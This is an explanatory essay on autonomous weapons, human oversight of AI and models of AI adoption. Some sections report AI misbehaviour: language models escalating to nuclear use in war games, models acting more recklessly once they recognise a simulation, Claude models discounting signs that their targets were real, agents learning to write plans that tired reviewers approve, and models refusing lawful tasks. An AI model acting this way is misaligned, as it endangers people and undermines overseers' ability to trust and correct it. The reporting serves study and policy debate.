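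A government could narrow the gap in responsibility by naming two people in advance, one to certify the weapon for a particular setting and one to decide whether to use it there, and by accepting liability for whatever neither could foresee. There would still be some deaths for which no one was to blame, as there are now with faulty bombs.

### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked in a 2013 report whether it could be right for machines to decide who dies even if they made no mistakes. The objection is that even a perfectly accurate weapon would wrong the people it killed, because a machine does not understand what it means to end a life. It treats the person it targets as a pattern in data, and that person has no human to appeal to for mercy.

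Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, replies that the victim's position is no better in ordinary modern war. Nobody can plead with a bomb dropped from several miles up, and human soldiers have killed in far more degrading ways than any machine would. Amanda Sharkey, who works on robot ethics, agrees that the weapons are dangerous, but in a 2019 paper she advises campaigners not to rely on arguments about dignity, because people mean such different things by the word.

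Birnbacher is right about how the death feels to the victim, but the objection can still hold as a claim about the attacker. Before the bomb fell, somebody had to judge that this target was worth the deaths, and could have refused. The objection is therefore strong against a weapon that targets people and weak against one that shoots down missiles. The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a similar distinction. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restricting the rest.

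### Whether machines could obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, makes the strongest humanitarian case for autonomy. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot could hold its fire in doubtful cases because it does not need to protect itself. He adds that it would not kill from fear or revenge, and that it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person could.

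Human conduct in war sets a low standard in some respects. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians. Stress also distorts what people see. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

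Arkin presents this as a goal for research and has supported a moratorium until someone demonstrates it. A convincing demonstration would test machines and trained soldiers in the same difficult encounters, with people who are surrendering, wounded or carrying a rifle for their own protection. If soldiers wrongly fired in one of every 1,000 encounters, then by the rule of three the machine would need to complete about 3,000 encounters without wrongly firing to show that it did better. Independent testers would also have to hire people to try to deceive the machine, since a real enemy would look for a disguise or gesture that fooled every copy of it at once.

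Most of the advantages Arkin describes do not require the machine to choose the target. A remote operator isn't in danger either, and can use the same sensors, with software that warns of possible mistakes. So the machine has to outperform a well-equipped remote operator as well as a frightened soldier in the street. The total harm also depends on the number of attacks. If a weapon made half as many errors per attack but was cheap enough that an army attacked three times as often, it would harm 50 per cent more civilians, just as Robodebt could create more false debts by sending more letters.

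After deployment, investigators would need to find out whom the weapon had killed. Armies often do not know this about their present weapons, so they lack the baseline that Arkin's claim depends on. No army is known to have published a comparison with that baseline.

### How automated responses could escalate a crisis

A weapon whose every attack was lawful could still help to start a war. Suppose two rival fleets each have systems that return fire automatically. One system misclassifies a collision between drones as an attack and disables a nearby rival vessel. The other fleet's system responds to this real attack, and the first system fires again. Such a "flash war" is usually compared to the Flash Crash in financial markets. An exchange can halt trading during a crash, but no equivalent body could halt both fleets.

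If each system needs five seconds to detect and answer an attack, and leaders need ten minutes to learn what is happening and agree to stop, the systems could exchange 120 responses before the leaders agree. The danger of extreme speed is greatest in cyberattacks and electronic jamming, because missiles and drones take longer than five seconds to arrive. Leaders would have more time during a physical attack, but they would still have to work out whether the other government had intended it.

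Delay has prevented disaster before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five US missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles. A system that retaliated as soon as it received the alarm could have started a nuclear war.

RAND Corporation researchers ran a war game set in East Asia in which both sides had widely deployed autonomous systems (*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong and colleagues, 2020). The speed of those systems led to escalation that the human players had not intended. This was a single exercise, so it cannot show how often such escalation would happen.

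Uncrewed weapons can also calm a crisis. When Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. Automatic missile defences may give leaders more time by making the first attack less damaging. Both examples support automating defence and surveillance more than automating retaliation.

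### War games with language models

Several researchers have tested how language models behave when they make the decisions in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn a model could announce one intention and do something else. Its options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

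At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever surrendered or gave in to the other side's demands, and threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline, so testing it only without a deadline would have made it seem safer than it was.

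*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared AI models with human players, which Payne's games did not. The researchers gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts, who worked in teams, and to earlier OpenAI models. People and models broadly agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their behaviour varied with the model and the instructions. When the researchers told a model to simulate a team of pacifists or of aggressive sociopaths, its decisions hardly changed. Such models could therefore badly mislead an army that used them to predict how different people would act.

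*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which copies of the same model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, and all of them tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare, and were most common with a model that had no safety training.

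These experiments have serious limits. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested. The games were text exercises in which nobody could die, and a model may have treated them as fiction, where crises usually get worse. Anthropic's newer models also behaved more recklessly in a simulated incident after correctly stating that it was simulated, so conduct in a game may not carry over to a real crisis. The experiments are still a good reason not to assume that a model will be cautious, and Payne's result with deadlines is directly relevant to situations where an army would most want a fast decision.

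No government is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear strike. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China agreed that people should keep control of that decision. A more immediate risk is that officers will ask a model for advice under time pressure and follow it.

### The UN talks

A limit on speed or targets puts a country at less of a disadvantage if its rivals accept it too, which is the practical case for a treaty. Countries have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (quoted in The Irish Times, *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the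 subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

At the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported or were open to such an agreement, according to Jurist. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

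The proposal became weaker during the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes in detail, though Løvold writes for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after objections from Russia, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

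The final text gives a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

Russia's legal point is partly correct, because the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. But those laws do not specify how much a commander must know about what a machine will attack, and Sparrow's argument depends on that question. States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage their use and sale, but it would not bind these two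 countries, which resisted one in November.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Without a treaty or statute, limits on autonomous weapons may depend on a supplier's contract. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms allowed military uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model or enforce these limits technically.

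In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing about who would decide how Claude could be used, not about a particular weapon.

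On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts. He also said he might use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court.

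Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The government had by then backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had secret access to models in use. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but not that it may impose sweeping penalties on one that disagrees with it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

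An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicts that the full court will probably agree to rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider bans.

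In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system creates uncertainty for the people who depend on it. A democratic version of this argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The argument would be stronger if Anthropic had been able to switch Claude off during an operation, but the court record in San Francisco indicates that it could not. The concern that a model might refuse a task is better founded, because training can lead it to do so even if the contract allows the task.

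Anthropic's claim about reliability has gained support since February. The company's own investigation found that Claude models had discounted signs that the computers they were attacking were real, a fault that would be dangerous in a weapon. Because the developer is well placed to know about such faults, the Pentagon has reason to require their disclosure and to test for them under Directive 3000.09, whoever has the final decision.

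Anthropic warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If so, other developers may keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do. But a supplier's refusal was always a weak limit on autonomous weapons. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns. Congress could set a limit that applied to all vendors and to the department.

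## Legal requirements for human oversight

Arms negotiators disagree about machines that choose whom to attack. AI researchers Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* for a much wider limit, under which people would always keep some control over an AI agent, whatever its job. Many governments have chosen a milder rule, which allows highly autonomous systems but requires a person to oversee them. This protects people only if the overseers can do what the rule requires.

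### The proposal not to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and her co-authors define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. This is the highest of five levels, ranked by how much of the program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, a simple processor returns an answer and doesn't affect what the program does next. At the levels in between, the model may choose which path the program follows, how to use a tool or whether the program continues.

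They then take 14 values, including accuracy, equity, privacy and safety, and judge the benefits and risks for each value at every level. Four of the values show the pattern:

| Value | Simple processor | Multi-step agent | Fully autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | People can easily find and fix errors | Errors build on one another and are harder to find | Acts on invented scenarios that nobody can verify |
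| Efficiency | Fast, but limited to basic operations | Improves complex work, but takes a long time to debug | As much automation as possible, with unpredictable use of resources |
| Privacy | Strict limits on data | Can build detailed profiles of users | Unrestricted access and sharing |
| Safety | Clear limits and full human oversight | Risks that nobody can predict or prevent | No limit on possible harm |

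Risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each level of autonomy, while efficiency could improve or worsen. Misplaced trust adds to these risks. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems.

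The argument's weakness is that it compares levels of autonomy only with each other. The table has no column for a person doing the same job without AI, so it doesn't show whether an agent would do more harm than the official or driver it replaced. A Waymo passenger gives up all control of the car, yet Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Mitchell and her co-authors mention the view that AI could offset human error, but they answer only that people should keep some control. Their ratings are also judgements that aren't based on measured rates of harm.

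This objection weakens the general claim about risk more than it weakens the proposed ban. Neither a Waymo car nor the eye-screening software can write new functions for itself, so the ban would not affect them. It could affect coding agents, which write and run code. An agent confined to a sandbox would still be within limits set in advance, but one with open internet access and a password that carries unrestricted permissions might not be. On that reading, the proposal amounts to a strict rule about access. The PocketOS deletion and Anthropic's security tests both support such a rule.

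### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act does not ban fully autonomous agents. Its main rule on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, welfare and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act does not cover military systems.

A company that sells a high-risk system must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

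- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so the law does not require a person to approve every action. The law is stricter about systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

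The benefit of a second reviewer depends on whether checking "separately" makes the two reviewers' errors independent. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of false matches for unrelated reasons, only 4 per cent will get past both. The second check could add almost nothing if both reviewers trust the machine for the same reason.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not yet apply. It was due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but a July 2026 amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The delay leaves people without this protection for longer, but it also leaves time to address a gap in the rule, which specifies what overseers must be able to do but sets no standard for how many errors they should catch.

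### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. Each added up numbers for five minutes, then received a small loan and chose how much to repay. The professionals later saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

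The researchers assigned 460 of the professionals to decide alone and 474 to receive advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 got a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. This last group was told that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

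Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, so a biased system could influence them even though they often rejected its recommendations.

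In interviews afterwards, participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. A rule that gives employees the power to object has little effect if they think their employer would prefer that they not use it.

In a University of Washington study, by contrast, people choosing candidates to interview tended to copy the bias in simulated AI recommendations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason of their own to disagree with the AI. Both experiments used invented hiring decisions, and neither shows how a recruiter behaves after a year with the same software. But they suggest that a warning about automation bias is a weak safeguard, since overseers can trust a system too much in one case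 and too little in the next.

### When an overseer makes decisions worse

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2.3 points.

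People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many oversight rules are supposed to work the same way.

The average hides an important difference. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). One research team found both outcomes with the same experimental design:

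| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analyze 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier study. Compared with the better of the human or the AI working alone, the loss from combining them was somewhat larger than before, at −0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand, but the agreement with the earlier study makes a serious error less likely.

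Some arithmetic explains why a good system is hard to oversee. Suppose each decision is either right or wrong, and the AI gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the AI's correct decisions. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

An AI that errs in 1 per cent of 10,000 decisions makes 100 errors. A reviewer who catches half of them leaves 50. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, that adds 99 errors, for a total of 149. To reduce the total below 100, this reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about one correct decision in 200. With an AI that errs in 20 per cent of cases, the same reviewer would cut errors from 2,000 to 1,080.

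The calculation counts all errors as equally bad, but lawmakers can weigh them differently. If the 50 errors the reviewer catches would each have put an innocent person in prison, and the 99 new ones each cause only a short delay, the review is clearly worth having. A person can also hear an appeal or explain a refusal, which gives people recourse even if it does not improve accuracy. But a government that requires a reviewer in order to reduce mistakes ought to know both *c* and *f*.

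### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Overseers also need to stay good at the task, and a Polish study of colonoscopy raised doubts about whether they do. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the share of examinations in which a doctor finds one is a standard measure of quality.

*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the study. Four centres introduced software that points out possible growths and used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

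Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the counts as 226 of 795 examinations before and 145 of 648 after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have come to depend on the software, but the study cannot establish that. Patients were not randomly assigned to the "before" and "after" groups, which differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a decline, but they did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

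The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study with the opposite result. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. They found no decline in performance in examinations without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study took place at a single centre and its team included developers of the software, so it does not settle the question either.

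Neither study tested the skill an overseer needs most, which is noticing what the software misses while it is running. The software can still benefit patients even if doctors lose some unaided skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. That loss of skill would matter if the software failed or a hospital wanted to stop using it.

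### How oversight rules can protect a bad system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 policies and finds that they assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt, because an agency that might have had to prove its software accurate and fair can say instead that a person makes the final decision.

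In the 2016 *Loomis* case, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider a prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend, made by a commercial formula whose workings were secret, partly because judges could disregard the prediction. That reasoning is sound only if judges can tell when the prediction is wrong, which is difficult when they don't know how the formula works.

Human oversight also provides someone to blame. After facial recognition software in Detroit led to the arrest of an innocent man, the police chief blamed the investigators' poor work. The investigators had made mistakes, but senior officials had chosen the software and the procedure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of employees blamed in this way. Green has also pointed out that overseers often have many cases and little time (Ford School, 2025).

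Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to justify the algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit both to public review. This would catch faults that someone reviewing the algorithm's output cannot correct, such as the lack of a legal basis for Robodebt's debts. It would also delay systems, including those that would treat people better than officials do now. An agency could reduce the delay by running a short trial and comparing the results with its officials' existing error rate.

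The critique also applies to current policy. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that human review is becoming the default safeguard in US public-sector AI policy, from a White House framework to state bills.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

AI agents make human oversight harder because a reviewer has to follow many fast steps instead of checking one score. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities the work requires. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on how automation erodes the skills that operators need in an emergency.

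Mitchell and colleagues fear that the damage could also spread to the agents. Developers train models partly on people's reactions, so a tired user who approves a plan because it reads well may teach the model to write plans that are easy to approve. Users would then check even less, and their approvals would become a worse guide for the next round of training. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop, and the evidence for it is indirect. Studies have found that people prefer models that flatter them, and users of coding agents describe approving actions without paying much attention, but neither finding shows that the whole loop occurs.

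Their remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's |
| Choice of what to review | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Managers plant known errors and see who catches them |
| Training | Staff regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Reviewers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks |
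| Job design | Nobody reviews work that they would gain from approving |

Most of these measures take time, which companies hope to save by using agents. The paper acknowledges that users may also dislike the friction and that managers could misuse records of how attentively each person works.

Mitchell and her co-authors also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that tired people may not read explanations, and that explanations can be wrong. The third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this has not been demonstrated, and that training on human approval reproduces the faults of the people who approve.

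Planted errors seem the most useful remedy because they measure *c* directly, while rechecking a sample of overrides measures *f*. The test must include enough planted errors, because a reviewer who catches all of 20 could still plausibly be missing about 14 per cent of similar ones.

### Using people where they add accuracy

The strongest defence of human oversight is that many of these failures come from giving people the wrong job. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits the bird results, where people had knowledge that the AI lacked. The recruiters and bankers also thought they were better than software at judging an applicant's particular circumstances.

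Reviewing only selected cases can also leave fewer errors. Suppose 60 of the AI's 100 errors fall among the 500 decisions it is least confident about, and a reviewer examines only those. With more time for each, the reviewer catches 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of the correct decisions. That removes 42 errors and adds about 13, leaving 71 instead of the 149 left by reviewing everything. The reviewer does not see the other 40 errors because the AI was confident about them, so someone would still need to check a random sample of the remaining decisions.

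Article 14 allows this approach because it requires oversight measures that suit the risk. Before it takes effect in December 2027, regulators could ask companies to test their systems with the kind of people who will oversee them, under a realistic workload, and to report how many errors those people caught and how many they introduced. If the overseers do more harm than good, the company would have to redesign their role or find another safeguard, and could not cite their presence as proof that the system is safe.

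## Models of how fast to hand decisions to AI

Several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have built mathematical models of how soon an organisation should let an AI system do more. A rule on human oversight settles who checks the system but leaves this question open. The models cover different decisions: spreading a technology through an economy, releasing a product, sharing authority between an AI and an older method, and launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of the numbers are assumptions, so the models are most useful for showing which assumption leads to which advice. Some letters stand for different things in different models.

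### Adopting a technology that may prove harmful

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which the paper calls a disaster. Sectors that can switch back then do so, but the damage continues in the others. The paper's example is a school system that cannot stop using language models after finding that they harm learning.

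Before any disaster, a sector should switch if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

- *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at yearly rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.
- α is how well the new technology suits the sector.
- μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then strike.
- η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
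- δ is the damage in that sector for each unit of *Q*ₙ.
- ρ is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future output counts for less.

The left side is the output gained now. The right side is the yearly risk of getting stuck multiplied by the sector's loss, which would be the old technology's future output plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In their example μ starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The formula then gives this path:

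| Years without a disaster | Estimated chance of disaster | Sectors switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors switched, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The safest sectors adopt AI first. Adoption then speeds up, because halving the estimated chance of disaster roughly doubles the extra damage that a sector can risk.

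In the last column, adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier, because it soon outperforms the old one, but then proceeds more slowly. One reason is that damage grows with the technology's quality, so a more powerful technology does more harm to a sector that cannot stop using it. The other is that when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate, output in the distant future counts almost as much as output today, so a few decades of delay loses little output compared with permanent damage.

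This result depends on damage growing with capability. In the online appendix to a later version of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assumed fixed damages and found that faster growth warranted faster adoption. They consider growing damages more realistic for AI. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a more capable agent can break into more systems. It is less plausible for a program that wrongly refuses a benefit, since the claimant loses the same amount however capable the program is.

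Firms switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm counts only the square root of the damage, so it treats damage of four times output as two times output. After 30 years, firms would have adopted the slower-growing technology in 92 per cent of sectors instead of the ideal 29 per cent. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since a use that is dangerous for society can be very profitable. A tax equal to the damage each firm ignores would correct both problems, but the government would need to know the damage in every sector. A simpler rule would ban the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

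### If people learn about harm only through use

In that model, people learn about the danger by waiting. The estimated chance of disaster falls even though nobody uses the slower-growing technology for the first 18 years. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and asks what happens if harm shows up only when people use the technology.

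His model has two periods. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period, and costs *d* if the technology is harmful, with *d* larger than *b*. The chance that it is harmful is μ, and *w* is the weight on the second period relative to the first. If a share *x* of possible users adopt at first, they discover any harm with probability *x*. Full adoption therefore reveals the truth, and if people can reverse it, it is worthwhile when

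*b* − μ*d* + *w*(1 − μ)*b* > 0

If *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and *w* = 0.9, then without learning, society should adopt only if μ is below 25 per cent. Learning raises the limit to about 39 per cent, because society can accept an expected loss in the first period in return for knowing what to do in the second.

If adoption is irreversible, early users are stuck with any harm they discover, and a partial rollout can be best. The draft misprints the formula for its size, but the payoff equation gives

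*x* = ½ + (*b* − μ*d*) / (2*w*μ(*d* − *b*))

With the same numbers, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent should begin with about 69 per cent of users, and one who puts it at 27 per cent should begin with about 45 per cent. Without the possibility of learning, the first planner should begin with all users and the second with none.

Gans expects lab tests to work best for physical products and least well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once everyone uses it. This is a good argument for testing some systems in real use, but his model assumes a planner who notices harm and acts on it at once. Under Robodebt, the Australian government kept averaging incomes for years after tribunals began to reject the method. Faster adoption produces more evidence, but this is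 useful only if somebody collects it and has the power to stop the system.

### Test first, then release or withdraw

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model the release of a single product by a developer who is more optimistic about its risks than society is. In their solution, the regulator allows immediate release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise it allows a test, often called a regulatory sandbox, on a limited number of people and uses the results to approve the product or withdraw it.

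Suppose *N* people could eventually use the product and the developer tests it on *n* of them. The test produces useful information with probability (*n*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of testers that guarantees a result and α, which is below 1, sets how quickly small tests become informative. The best size is

*n* = κ (αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Λ is the expected future gain per person from having the information, divided by the expected loss to society from each additional tester, with both weighted for the length of the two periods. With a million people, κ = 10,000, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.01, the best test has 2,500 people and a 50 per cent chance of producing information. The expected loss to society from each tester is 100 times the expected later gain per person, but the test is still worthwhile because a million people share the gain. The calculation adds up everyone's gains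 and losses, so it does not determine who should be a tester or whether those people agreed.

Making developers pay for harm may not stop them from releasing a dangerous product if they expect less harm than society does. A developer who would earn 50 from a product and expects to pay 20 in damages would release it, even if society expects damages of 100. A tax paid in advance could correct for this, but only if the regulator knew the developer's true beliefs, and developers could lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

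To prove that this policy is best, the model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs. An overly fearful regulator would therefore block good products, and the outcome would still be ideal by the model's measure. The model also treats an irreversible release as a single decision to permit or forbid it, which leaves out Gans's small first rollout.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of testing before wider release. Utah's prescription pilot also starts with a limited number of patients, but by the rule of three, a test of that size can miss serious errors that matter in wide use. A regulator would have to choose κ with the rarest important harm in mind.

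### Moving authority as evidence arrives

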